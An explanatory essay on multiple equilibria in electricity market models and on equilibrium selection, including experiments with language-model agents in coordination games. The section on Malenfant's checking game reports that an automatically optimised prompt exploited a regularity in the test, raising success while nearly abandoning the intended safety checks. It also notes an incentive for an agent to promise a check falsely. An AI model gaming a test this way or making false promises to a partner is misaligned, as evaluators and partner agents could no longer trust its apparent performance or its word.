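Many electricity markets have a few firms large enough to influence the price and a "competitive fringe" of smaller firms that take the price as given. *Strategic investment decisions in an oligopoly with a competitive fringe* (Devine and Siddiqui, 2022) models such a market using figures that represent the Irish power system in 2025. Two price-making firms lead, and two fringe firms follow. Every firm decides how much generating capacity to build and how much electricity to commit to selling in each of five periods, which range from low summer demand to the winter peak. Each leader works out how the fringe will respond to its decisions, including whether the fringe will build.

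Firm 1 starts with 2,729 MW of old plant of various types, firm 2 with 1,940 MW of old baseload plant, and the fringe firms 3 and 4 with 404 MW and 234 MW of old plant. The only new plant any firm builds in the results is mid-merit plant, which typically runs when demand is moderate or high. It costs €34 per MWh to run, compared with €41.10 for old mid-merit plant and €48.87 for old baseload plant, but each new megawatt also costs €67,268 a year in investment.

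Devine and Siddiqui also solved a version in which the price-makers do not correctly anticipate the fringe's response, and the results are very different. The price-makers hold back output and build no new capacity, each fringe firm builds 1,736 MW to fill the gap, and firm 1 earns less than it would under perfect competition.

The program searches for equilibria of the full model by having the two price-makers respond to each other in turn until neither changes its decisions. Devine and Siddiqui ran it from 2,000 random starting points, and it reached an equilibrium from 72 of them. It succeeded in 62 of the 1,000 runs that solved firm 1's problem first, but in only 10 of the 1,000 that solved firm 2's first. These runs included a preliminary step that moved each starting point towards one that met both price-makers' first-order conditions. Without that step, only 2 of 2,000 runs succeeded.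 The results are listed run by run, so some of the 72 may be the same equilibrium.

Firm 1's profit ranges from zero to €12.98 million across these runs, and firm 2's from €50,000 to €6.8 million. The equilibria differ in the firms' combined profit as well as in how it is split. Firm 2 always earns more than it would under perfect competition, but firm 1 does in only two thirds of the successful runs. In 80% of the successful runs, the price-makers together build 2,941 MW, although the split between them varies widely. In one run neither builds anything, and the fringe builds 2,852 MW instead.

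Consumer costs stay relatively constant across the equilibria, as Devine and Siddiqui conclude. They conclude the same of market prices, but prices in individual periods vary a good deal. Every successful run ended in one of three sets of prices, which differ in the two periods of highest demand.

| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 59 | 12 | 1 |
| Price at high winter demand (€/MWh) | 41.10 | 34 | 58.59 |
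| Price at winter peak (€/MWh) | 65.19 | 72.4 | 47.79 |
| Consumer costs compared with perfect competition | +1.7% | +2.1% | +0.9% |
| Firm 3's profit (€ million) | 17.1 | 22.1 | 17.1 |
| Firm 4's profit (€ million) | 0.7 | 3.6 | 0 |

The two prices for set B are this report's own calculations from firm 3's profit and the consumer costs. An earlier version of the paper, Devine and Siddiqui (2020), *Modelling an electricity market oligopoly with a competitive fringe and generation investments*, gives the price at high winter demand as 31, but at that price set B would have the lowest consumer costs instead of the highest.

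The peak price is about 50% higher in set B than in set C, yet consumers' annual costs differ by only about 1%, because the fringe can build new plant. Each period represents 1,752 hours, so a new megawatt pays for itself if the amounts by which the price exceeds €34 add up to €38.40 over the five periods. In all three sets they add up to between €38.29 and €38.40 (own calculation). The price-makers can move this excess from one period to another but cannot increase it, because the fringe would then build. New plant also just pays for itself under perfect competition, which explains why market power adds so little to the annual bill. A household that uses power all year would pay nearly the same in every equilibrium, but the costs of a factory that runs mainly at the winter peak would depend on which equilibrium occurs.

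Firm 1 sometimes sells at a loss to keep the fringe from building new plant. In the first successful run, it uses old mid-merit plant at a cost of €41.10 in a period when the price is €34, and loses about €5 million over the year. If it stopped, firm 3's old plant would supply the power instead and the price would rise. New plant would then be profitable for the fringe, and would reduce the €21.7 million that firm 1 earns from its old mid-merit plant at the winter peak.

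There are many equilibria because, at a given price, it makes no difference to the market which firm generates. Devine and Siddiqui compare the first two successful runs, which have the same prices, but firm 1 builds 2,765 MW and firm 2 builds 176 MW in one, while firm 1 builds all 2,941 MW in the other. Once one firm has committed, the other has no reason to change its plans, because raising the price would bring in the fringe and cutting it by €1 would let a firm sell at most 0.11 MW more. In the two-node market with a full line, the equilibria differed only in how the two sides divided the gains. In the Irish model they also differ in carbon emissions, because old baseload plant emits 1.17 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh and new mid-merit plant emits 0.30.

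The order in which the program solves the firms' problems also affects who profits. When it solved firm 2's problem first, firm 2 earned much more than under perfect competition and firm 1 earned much less. Devine and Siddiqui take this as a sign that it pays to invest before one's competitors. That seems too strong, because the price-makers in the model decide simultaneously and only the program has an order. Measuring the advantage of investing first would require a model in which one firm does so. Of the successful runs, 82% ended in set A, but that share depends on the solver and its starting points and leaves out the 1,928 runs that failed, so it is not the probability of set A in a real market.

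Investments can also differ between equilibria when firms plan over several years. Wogrin, Barquin and Centeno (2013), in *Capacity Expansion Equilibria in Liberalized Electricity Markets*, let companies choose their investments while anticipating a market whose competitiveness the modeller can adjust. Their case study has several solutions, and companies may invest different amounts in each one.

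### Three equilibria from one producer and one consumer

Several equilibria can arise even when nobody has market power, every cost curve is convex and every benefit curve is concave. Gerard, Leclere and Philpott (2017), in *On risk averse competitive equilibrium*, give an example with one producer and one consumer, who both take prices as given. The producer makes x units, at a cost of 5.75x², before learning which of two scenarios will occur. Once the scenario is known, the producer can make z more units, at a cost of 0.5z² in scenario 1 or 1.75z² in scenario 2. The consumer then buys y units, which she values at 4y − y² in scenario 1 and 9.6y − 5y² in scenario 2.

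Both agents are risk-averse. They know only that the probability of scenario 1 lies between ¼ and ¾, and they judge each plan by its worst expected result over that range. The market has three equilibria.

| | Low prices | Middle prices | High prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in scenario 1 | 1.2256 | 1.2358 | 1.2478 |
| Price in scenario 2 | 2.0698 | 2.1095 | 2.1564 |
| Units made in advance | 0.162 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
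| Scenario that is worse for the producer | 2 | neither | 1 |
| Producer's risk-adjusted welfare | 0.798 | 0.821 | 0.845 |
| Consumer's risk-adjusted welfare | 2.152 | 2.134 | 2.113 |

This report calculated the third and fourth rows. It also calculated which welfare figure belongs where, and the paper has them the other way round. No equilibrium is better than another for both agents.

The producer's own pessimism sustains each of the outer equilibria. If scenario 2 is worse for the producer, the producer gives it a probability of ¾. Because the price is higher in scenario 2, producing in advance then looks attractive. The extra output lowers the price in both scenarios, but about four times as much in scenario 2, which makes scenario 2 the worse one. If scenario 1 is worse, the producer expects a lower price on average and makes less in advance. The price in scenario 2 then stays high enough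 for scenario 1 to remain the worse one. In a third equilibrium, between these two, the producer earns the same in both scenarios (own calculation).

The three sets of prices are only a few percent apart, and only a small range of parameters leads to three equilibria. PATH, a well-known solver for equilibrium problems, found only the middle equilibrium from every starting point on a 100 × 100 grid, although all three lay within the grid. Gerard and colleagues then used a price-adjustment method, which raises a price when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when supply exceeds demand. It reached the two outer equilibria from two starting points. Another method, FastMarket, found the same two.

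The middle equilibrium is unstable, so after a small disturbance, price adjustment would move the market further away from it. PATH therefore found only the equilibrium at which a real market would be least likely to stay, and missed the two at which it could settle. A modeller who relied on PATH alone would have had 10,000 identical results and might well have reported a unique equilibrium. Price adjustment can find the two stable equilibria but misses the unstable one.

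The multiplicity disappears if the two agents can trade risk completely, which means that each scenario has a contract paying 1 if it occurs, and the agents can buy and sell any number of these contracts. In the low-price equilibrium, the producer gives scenario 2 a probability of ¾. The consumer is worse off in scenario 1, so she gives scenario 2 a probability of only ¼. Money in scenario 2 is therefore worth more to the producer than to the consumer, and the reverse is true in scenario 1. Both gain if the consumer gives the producer money in scenario 2 in return for money in scenario 1, so the original plans are no longer an equilibrium.

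With complete trading, contract prices must equal a set of probabilities that both agents use. Gerard and colleagues prove that these probabilities are the worst ones for the agents' joint welfare and that the equilibrium decisions maximise that welfare, so the market has a single function to maximise. If both agents' payoffs are strictly concave and every probability in the range gives both scenarios some chance, only one set of decisions maximises this function. For prices to be unique too, a single probability must be the worst for joint welfare. In this example, the equilibrium that PATH found does not survive complete trading, but the high-price equilibrium does, because both agents already give scenario 1 a probability of ¾ (own calculation).

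### Deciding whether any equilibrium exists

When a solver finds no equilibrium, either none exists or the solver missed it. *When Nash meets Stackelberg* (Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that can distinguish these cases for one class of games, and proves that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is extremely hard in general.

In these games, each leader has its own followers. In the main application, the leaders are governments that tax carbon emissions and trade energy with one another, and each government's followers are its country's energy producers. Each leader's payoff must be linear in its own and its followers' choices taken together, and the followers' problems must be convex. If the followers have several possible responses, the algorithm assumes that they choose the one their leader prefers.

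This kind of difficulty is called Σ₂ᵖ-hardness. For a problem in the more familiar class NP, a short hint is enough to check a yes answer quickly. If the question is whether some of the numbers 2, 3 and 7 add up to 10, the hint "3 and 7" settles it. Now suppose the question is whether at least one of 8 and 9 cannot be made by adding numbers from that list. The answer is yes, because 8 cannot, but the hint "8" does not settle it. Checking it still requires ruling out every selection from the list, and the number of selections doubles with each number added. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of this kind, which ask whether some choice defeats every possible response.

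Whether an equilibrium exists is a similar question, since it asks whether there is a set of choices that no deviation can improve on. Carvalho and colleagues show how to turn any question about sums and ranges like the one above into a game between two leaders, each with one follower, that has a pure equilibrium exactly when the answer is yes. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is therefore at least as hard as every problem in Σ₂ᵖ. Complexity theorists generally believe that the hardest of these problems would take impractically long even on a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. A mixed equilibrium always exists in these two-leader games if every player's choices are bounded, but if even one leader's choices are unbounded, deciding whether one exists is just as hard as deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists.

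This is a result about the worst case, and many actual markets may be easy. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Describe each leader's options exactly. The conditions for a follower's best response come in pairs, and at least one condition in each pair must hold with equality. For example, a power station may stand idle, or the price may just cover its cost. Choosing one condition from every pair gives a region with flat sides, and the leader's options consist of all these regions together.
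2. Fill in the gaps between the regions, so that anything between two permitted options is also permitted.
3. Find a pure equilibrium of the filled-in game, or show that it has none.
4. If a leader's choice in that equilibrium falls in a gap, write it as a weighted average of real options. The leader chooses among these options at random, with the weights as probabilities.

The game about the opening and closing paragraphs shows why this works. If "opening" is 0 and "closing" is 1, filling in the gap also lets players choose any number in between. The filled-in game has only one equilibrium, where both players choose ½, and step 4 turns this into choosing each paragraph half the time (own calculation). Payoffs are linear, so a random choice between two options has the same expected payoff as the corresponding point between them.

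Conversely, the averages of any mixed equilibrium of the original game would form a pure equilibrium of the filled-in game. If step 3 shows that the filled-in game has no equilibrium, this therefore proves that the original game has none either, pure or mixed. The proof may be enormous, because twenty pairs of conditions can already give more than a million regions. To search only for pure equilibria, Carvalho and colleagues also require in step 3 that every choice lie in a real region.

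A faster version of the algorithm starts with a few regions for each leader. When it finds an equilibrium of this partial game, it checks whether any leader could gain by moving to an option in a missing region. If so, it adds that region and tries again. If the partial game has no equilibrium, it adds more regions, since the full game might still have one.

An equilibrium of the partial game is not reliable without this check. Suppose one leader chooses x, which can be zero or any positive number, to make xξ as small as possible. The other chooses ξ, either between −5 and −1 or between 1 and 5, to make (x + 1)ξ as small as possible. If the program has included only the range from 1 to 5, it finds an equilibrium at x = 0 and ξ = 1. With both ranges available, the second leader always prefers ξ = −5. The first leader then wants x to be as large as possible, and since x has no upper limit,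 there is no equilibrium. (This example adapts one in the paper, in which the second leader minimises xξ. There, x = 0 and ξ = 1 remain an equilibrium even with both ranges.)

Carvalho and colleagues tested their algorithms on 250 artificial energy markets, with two to seven countries and up to three producers in each, and on a case study of Chile and Argentina. The version that starts with a few regions was considerably faster than the one that lists every region first. They solved 50 of the artificial markets four times each, with and without international trade, and with and without tax revenue among the governments' aims. They did this partly to see whether governments that treat a carbon tax as income reduce emissions further.

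### What a reported equilibrium can hide

Many energy models do not fit the assumptions of such an exact algorithm or are too large for it. Modellers then look for candidate equilibria and test whether any player could gain by deviating. Brotcorne and colleagues, who study a market with limits or charges on pollution, start their search from a grid of bids. With three values for each bid, a market with two companies and two technologies has 81 starting points. For a three-region market based on Chile, they used only two values per bid, which still gave 512 starting points. From each point, a solver looks for bids that meet the first-order conditions. The team discards a candidate if any company could gain more than a small tolerance by deviating. In the Chilean case, the solver found a candidate from only 32% of starting points on average, and it took about 78 attempts to find the first verified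 equilibrium.

This test depends on how well the solver searches for deviations. A company's profit may have several peaks, and a solver that stops at a lower one will miss the most profitable deviation. Devine and Siddiqui's program, which alternates between the price-makers, has the same weakness. Testing candidates also gives no information about equilibria that the search never reached. At some pollution limits, Brotcorne and colleagues found no equilibrium even with a finer grid, and they could not tell whether one existed. Their figures on speed and success cover only the searches that found an equilibrium, so they overstate the method's reliability.

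To study how a market changes as a pollution limit tightens, Brotcorne and colleagues can start each search from the last equilibrium they verified. This saves time and helps the program follow the same equilibrium from one limit to the next. However, the resulting graph shows only one path, with no indication that others exist.

The two-node market from the previous section shows how misleading a single path can be. When the line can carry 1 unit, the price can be anything from 5 to 6. Suppose a modeller has found the equilibrium with bids of 3.5 and 7.5, where the price is 5.5, and then reduces the line's capacity to 0.9. If the program lets the generator respond first, the generator raises its bid to 3.9 and the price rises to 5.7. If the consumer responds first, she lowers her bid to 7.1 and the price falls to 5.3. Both results are equilibria, so the order in the program determines whether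 the modeller reports that a smaller line raises or lowers the price. The smaller line widens the range of possible prices to between 4.6 and 6.4 (own calculation).

A program that stops at the first equilibrium it verifies can cause a similar problem. Brotcorne and colleagues saw small, irregular changes in price as they varied the pollution limit. These changes reflected which of several equilibria the program happened to find first, and a reader could easily mistake them for effects of the limit.

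Another approach is to search for the best and worst equilibria by some measure. In the algorithm by Carvalho and colleagues, a modeller can add a goal to step 3, such as minimising or maximising emissions. When all the regions are included, that step covers every equilibrium, so the lowest and highest values it finds are true limits if the solver completes its search. Limits from a sample of runs, such as the range of firm 1's profits in the Irish model, are weaker because there may be equilibria outside them.

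Even exact limits do not show which values between them belong to equilibria. In the market with three equilibria, the consumer's welfare ranges from 2.113 to 2.152, but only one value in between belongs to an equilibrium, and that equilibrium is unstable. Which equilibrium is "best" or "worst" also depends on whose interests the modeller measures. The low-price equilibrium is the best of the three for the consumer and the worst for the producer.

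If the solver finds no equilibrium, a modeller may report the point of minimum disequilibrium. For each possible set of choices, the modeller calculates how much each player could gain by changing only its own choice, then adds up these gains. The total is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so the point with the smallest total is the closest to an equilibrium by this measure.

Stoft's two identical markets have no pure equilibrium when the line between them can carry 0.1 units. The generators' total gain from deviating is smallest when each produces 5.30 units, at a price of 4.70. Each then earns 19.61 and could gain only 0.19, or about 1%, by changing its output (own calculation). A generator could obtain this gain by raising its output to 5.50 or by cutting it to 4.45. Either change would fill the line, which carries no power at the reported point. The small gain could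 be mistaken for a numerical error in a true equilibrium. A reader who saw only the output and the price would not know that generators have a reason to change their output, or that the line could become congested if they did.

Adding up the gains can also hide which player is dissatisfied. A total of 0.38 could mean a gain of 0.19 for each generator, or 0.38 for one and nothing for the other. When firms differ greatly in size, a gain that is negligible in the total could exceed a small firm's entire profit.

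A positive total does not prove that no equilibrium exists either, because the solver may have stopped before reaching the true minimum. The preliminary step in Devine and Siddiqui minimises a related quantity, which measures how far a point is from meeting the first-order conditions rather than how much the firms could gain. That quantity was still above zero at the end of the step in 57% of the runs that went on to reach an equilibrium.

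## Choosing between two equilibria: the criteria, and what people and language models do

In the energy models, the solver's starting point often determined which equilibrium it found. Agents in an actual game have no solver to choose for them, so each needs some reason to expect the others to play their part in the same equilibrium. Game theorists have proposed several selection criteria, or rules for picking one equilibrium, but these sometimes pick different ones.

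### Two agents who can check for each other

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) designed a game for language models that has this problem. Two agents each have a case with several options, one of which is unsafe. An agent cannot see which of its own options is unsafe, but its partner can find out by checking and can then post a warning. Checking reduces the partner's payoff by 0.10 and makes it give up a simple task of its own worth 0.35. Each agent earns 0.15 for a correct final choice in its own case, and another 0.50 if both final choices are correct.

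Malenfant reduces this dialogue to a table by assuming that agents pass on what they learn, that their partners use it correctly, and that an agent without a warning chooses wrongly.

| | Partner checks | Partner does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent checks** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Agent does not check** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

If both agents check, an agent that stops checking reduces its payoff from 0.55 to 0.50. If neither checks, an agent that starts checking reduces its payoff from 0.35 to −0.10. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria.

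Suppose an agent thinks its partner will check with probability p. Checking then earns 0.65p − 0.10 on average, and not checking earns 0.35 + 0.15p, so checking is better only if p is above 0.90. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each agent checks with probability 0.90 and earns 0.485 on average (own calculation). It is fragile because an agent that expects its partner to check slightly less often does best by never checking.

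The players here are separate agents rather than objectives within one model. But most selection criteria use only the payoffs, so they apply equally to both.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten defined the two best-known criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for every player than any other equilibrium. Here the payoff-dominant equilibrium is checking, which gives each agent 0.55 instead of 0.35. The criterion relies on players trusting each other to recognise the better equilibrium and act on it.

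Risk dominance matters when the players are unsure what the other will do. In a two-player game with two options each, for each equilibrium we multiply what the two players would lose by deviating alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The product is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 if both check and 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 if neither does, so not checking is risk-dominant. Because the game is symmetric, the risk-dominant option is also the one that earns more on average against a partner who is equally likely to do either. Checking earns 0.225 against such a partner, and not checking earns 0.425 (own calculation).

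This would hold even if checking subtracted nothing from an agent's payoff, because checking would still be the better choice only against a partner who checks more than 70% of the time. To make checking risk-dominant, a designer would have to raise the team reward from 0.50 to more than 0.90, or cut the value of the agent's own task from 0.35 to less than 0.15 (own calculation). Checking is riskier in larger teams. If ten agents must all check for the team to succeed, checking is the better choice for one agent only when each of the others checks with a probability of at least about 98.8% (own calculation from Malenfant's formula).

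Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when it conflicts with risk dominance. Harsanyi reversed this in 1995 and chose risk dominance instead. The disagreement is about players' beliefs, since fully rational players who are certain of each other's rationality can still lack a reason to be 90% sure of each other's choice.

Neither criterion selects an equilibrium in the game between helpfulness and harmlessness, where one equilibrium is a full answer and the other is a refusal. Each objective prefers a different equilibrium, so neither equilibrium is payoff-dominant. The product of the losses is 1 for both, so neither is risk-dominant (own calculation). The choice has to depend on something outside the payoff table, such as the order of moves. The next section covers a further criterion, truthful offers, for games in which several principals make offers to one agent.

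### Small errors about the payoffs

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Carlsson and van Damme reached risk dominance differently, by dropping the assumption that everyone knows the payoffs exactly. Liu, Dalton and colleagues note in *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) that small imperfections in information can lead players to use thresholds, which makes the prediction more precise.

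Suppose each agent sees the cost of checking with a tiny error of its own. If the cost is above 0.15, checking is not worthwhile even when the partner is certain to check. If an agent sees a cost just below 0.15, there is about an even chance that its partner sees a higher cost and does not check. Checking is worthwhile at this cost only if the partner is almost certain to check, so the agent does not check either. An agent that sees a slightly lower cost then has the same problem, and so on downwards. The argument stops only at the cost where an even chance of the partner checking is enough to make checking worthwhile. That cost is −0.10, meaning that someone would have to pay the agents 0.10 for each check (own calculation).

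The same argument also works upwards from the other end. If an agent were paid more than 0.35 to check, it would check regardless of what its partner did, and the reasoning from there leads to the same cutoff. Only one equilibrium remains, in which neither agent checks at the actual cost of 0.10.

This result depends on the errors being private. If both agents see the same figure and know that they do, neither has to worry about what the other saw, and both equilibria exist again. Two copies of a model that read the same payoffs in the same prompt are close to this case, so the argument gives little reason to expect them not to check. The argument is more relevant to systems that each estimate costs from their own data.

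### Rare mistakes in a large population

In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, modeled equilibrium selection in a population whose members play the game repeatedly and don't need to reason about each other. Occasionally a member revises its choice, usually to the best response to what the population is doing, but sometimes to something else by mistake. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there in the long run as mistakes become extremely rare.

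In the checking game with a population of 100, if everyone starts out checking, it takes 10 mistakes to reach the point where checking stops being the best response, whereas if nobody checks, it takes 90 mistakes to reach that point (own calculation). As mistakes become rarer, the switch that takes 90 mistakes becomes far less likely than the one that takes 10, so the population spends almost all its time not checking.

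Stochastic stability describes the long run, which can be too long to matter. If 1% of revisions are mistakes, a population of 100 that starts out checking would need about 160 million revisions, on average, to accumulate the 10 mistakes (own calculation). Over any shorter period, the starting point predicts the population's behavior better than stochastic stability does. The result also depends on how members revise their choices. Under some rules based on imitating successful members, the payoff-dominant equilibrium can emerge instead.

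Risk dominance, global games and stochastic stability all select the same equilibrium in this game, but they can select different ones in games with more players or options.

### Attitude to risk

Members of the population in these models care only about average payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, examine what happens when they are also averse to risk or attracted to it. An agent values an uncertain payoff R at

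(1/β) · log E[exp(βR)]

where E is the average over what the partner might do. When β is zero, this is just the average payoff. A positive β gives extra weight to good results, so the agent is risk-seeking, and a negative β gives extra weight to bad ones.

Let a and b be the payoffs to checking when the partner does and does not check, and c and d the payoffs to not checking in the same two cases. Checking is then the better choice if the share of the population that checks is above

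(exp(βd) − exp(βb)) / (exp(βa) − exp(βc) + exp(βd) − exp(βb))

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that when every mistake is equally likely and the population is large enough, the long-run outcome depends on whether this threshold is above or below one half. For the checking game, the threshold has the following values (own calculation).

| Attitude to risk | β | Share that must check | Long-run outcome |
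|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | −5 | 98.8% | Nobody checks |
| Neutral | 0 | 90% | Nobody checks |
| Risk-seeking | 5 | 59.8% | Nobody checks |
| Strongly risk-seeking | 10 | 25.4% | Everybody checks |

The outcome changes at a β of about 6.3. An agent with this attitude to risk would value an even chance of 0.55 or −0.10 as highly as a certain 0.44, although the gamble averages only 0.225. If mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, as in the paper's other learning rule, the outcome changes at about 9.1 (own calculation).

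In general, a sufficiently risk-seeking population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and a sufficiently risk-averse one selects the maximin equilibrium, in which each player's choice has the best worst case. In the checking game, the worst case is −0.10 for an agent that checks and 0.35 for one that does not, so not checking is the maximin choice. If one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, the population selects it in the long run whatever its attitude to risk.

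Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that attitude to risk could be used to steer which equilibrium a population reaches. In this game that would be drastic, because a designer would have to make agents take bets that look very bad on average, and it would be hard to limit that disposition to decisions about checking. Changing the rewards so that checking becomes the safe choice seems preferable where a designer can do it.

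### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out for reasons other than the payoffs. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. All 100 matching pairs are equally good and equally safe, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance favors any of them. Yet people tend to choose 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such choices focal points.

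A focal point works only if players share a sense of what stands out and know that they share it. In the checking game, a focal point could favour either equilibrium. Even with the same payoffs, an instruction that calls one option "verify your partner's safety" might make checking focal, while one that describes the agent's own task as the normal job might make not checking focal. The criterion is therefore hard to use for prediction, because someone has to find out what stands out to those particular players. It can be very useful in design, because labels are easy to change.

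### What language models did in the checking game

Malenfant tested eighteen models on the full dialogue game, including the warnings and final choices. The five that Malenfant accessed through an online service each played three sets of 15 episodes with the payoffs given above.

| Model | Checked | Information reached the partner | Both final choices correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
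| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.1% | 51.1% | 22.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44.4% | 44.4% | 20.0% |
| Fable 5 | 26.7% | 2.2% | 0% |

Of the other thirteen models, all with openly available weights, eleven got both choices right in at most 1.2% of episodes, compared with 11.7% for agents that chose at random among valid actions. Some of these failures were unrelated to equilibrium selection. Gemma-2-2B checked 77.8% of the time but seldom got the information to its partner, and Mistral NeMo 12B rarely produced a valid answer.

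GPT-5.6 Sol appears to follow payoff dominance, but its behaviour at other checking costs suggests that it simply compares the payoff when both agents check with the payoff when neither does. These payoffs are equal at a cost of 0.30. Between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents would still do better if both checked, but each would gain by not checking, so the only equilibrium is for neither to check. Sol still checked 98.9% of the time at a cost of 0.15 and 70.0% at 0.30, but only 4.4% at 0.40. Comparing only these two outcomes makes sense for an agent whose partner is sure to reach the same decision, but could lower its payoff if the partner decides independently.

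Claude Opus 4.8 showed a similar pattern, checking 100% of the time when checking was free and 45.6% of the time at a cost of 0.30. Fable 5 was much more cautious. It checked 55.6% of the time when checking was free and only 5.6% of the time at a cost of 0.15.

To separate incentives from doubts about the partner, Malenfant scripted the partner to check every time and varied both the cost of checking and the agent's share of the team reward. Each model made 3,015 decisions. An agent that maximises its own payoff should check when its share is above 0.35 plus the cost. Sol switched almost exactly at that threshold, with an average error of 0.013, as did Nemotron-3 Ultra, with an error of 0.024. Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where checking would reduce its own payoff, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Its low rate of checking in the full game therefore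 does not seem to come from unwillingness to give up some of its own payoff to benefit a partner. It may come from doubt about the partner or from difficulty with the longer dialogue, where fewer than half of its outputs were valid.

Successful outcomes do not prove that agents are checking, either. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve Muse Spark's prompt, and its success rate rose from 22.2% to 100% while its checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts relied on a regularity in the test, where the option with the highest visible score was always the unsafe one. Removing the regularity cut success to 12.5%, and reversing it cut success to zero. The agents had learned to avoid errors without a warning, which the table assumes to be impossible, so training had not moved them from one of the table's equilibria to another. A second training method, which rewarded a check only if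 it improved the result across several hidden versions of the same case, brought Muse Spark to 100% checking and 100% success in all three conditions.

### People and models when the weakest effort counts

The best-known human evidence comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), in which groups played minimum-effort games. Each player chooses an effort level, and the lowest choice determines what the group produces. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) uses a version with ten players and efforts from 0 to 10, in which each player earns twice the lowest effort minus its own effort.

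Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. A player who does more than the others gains nothing from the extra effort, and a player who does less loses more from the group's lower output than they save in effort. Everyone earns 10 at full effort and nothing at zero, so full effort is payoff-dominant. But for a player choosing between 10 and 0, full effort is the better choice only if the chance that all nine others choose 10 is above one half. If the others choose independently, each must choose 10 with a probability of at least 92.6% (own calculation), which is close to the 90% in the checking game.

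People generally fail to reach the best equilibrium in large groups. Kumar and colleagues report that average effort in this and later experiments settles at about 3 to 4 within five to ten rounds. Effort declines because anyone who chose more than the lowest effort in one round wasted the difference and is tempted to choose less in the next. The group can therefore end up with the worse outcome even if nobody prefers it. These results are strong evidence against using payoff dominance to predict what people do in large groups.

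Language models did considerably better. Kumar and colleagues ran 50 five-round simulations for each of 41 open-weight models, and play was close to the best outcome 64% of the time. In two other games, it was close only 0.5% and 2.4% of the time. Those games have no good equilibrium to select, because a selfish player does best by taking from the common pool, or by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. The models therefore seem to be good at coordinating, not generally willing to make sacrifices. Larger models played closer to the best outcome. Asking models to consider what others were thinking helped a little, but asking them to reason step by step did not.

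One likely reason for the difference is that each simulation tested a single model, and copies of a model are more likely than a group of strangers to make the same choice.

### Stag hunts, with and without messages

The stag hunt is a simpler coordination game in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Liu and colleagues tested seven models, each playing the game repeatedly in groups of its own copies. Players who chose stag received a payoff of 4 if enough players did so and 0 otherwise, while those who chose hare always received 2. The models spoke in turn and could see what earlier players had chosen.

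In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, Liu and colleagues reversed some players' choices and showed the reversed choices to everyone else. With one player in five reversed, the models' original choices would have been enough for a stag in 97.2% of rounds. With four in five reversed, the figure was still 77.8%, although the reversals cut actual success to 12.3%. The models thus kept trying to coordinate even after the visible results had turned bad.

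However, this game is much easier than the checking game. A player who thinks the others choose independently should hunt stag if each of them is more than about 39% likely to do so (own calculation), while the threshold for checking is 90%. So high rates of cooperation in this game do not imply that the same models would check.

Without messages, coordination can fail completely. In the stag hunt experiment in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents that could not communicate cooperated 0% of the time. Agents from a single model family, also without communication, cooperated 52.2% of the time. Once they could send one-word messages, they cooperated every time and usually sent the word "stag".

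Messages might be less effective in the checking game than in Liu and colleagues' version of the stag hunt. A hare hunter in their version earns 2 whatever the others do, so it has no reason to mislead them. In the checking game, an agent that does not intend to check earns 0.50 if its partner checks and 0.35 if its partner does not, so it has a reason to promise falsely that it will check.

### What stands out to a model

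In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether models share people's focal points. They gave more than 20 models two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players had to either pick any answer, guess what someone else would pick, or try to match a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The measure was how likely two players were to give the same answer, adjusted for the number of options.

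Models agreed with each other more than people did when just picking an answer, but people improved more when trying to match each other's answers. In that matching task, models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where models tended to favour central options while people used a wider range of cues.

More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in the list, which is useless as a focal point when each player sees a different order. The models matched or surpassed people on both sets when the prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, but asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect. The models therefore seem to have had the relevant cultural knowledge but not to have used it by default.

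Aharon and colleagues also found that models from the same family coordinated better than models from a mix of families. A developer who tests a model only with others from its family will therefore overestimate how well it coordinates with models from other families.

### Differences between developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models coordinated at similar rates, from 62% to 85%, but their rates of cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or generation.

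These rates also changed between model generations. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. If a company replaces an agent with a newer version, its partners' best responses could therefore change too.

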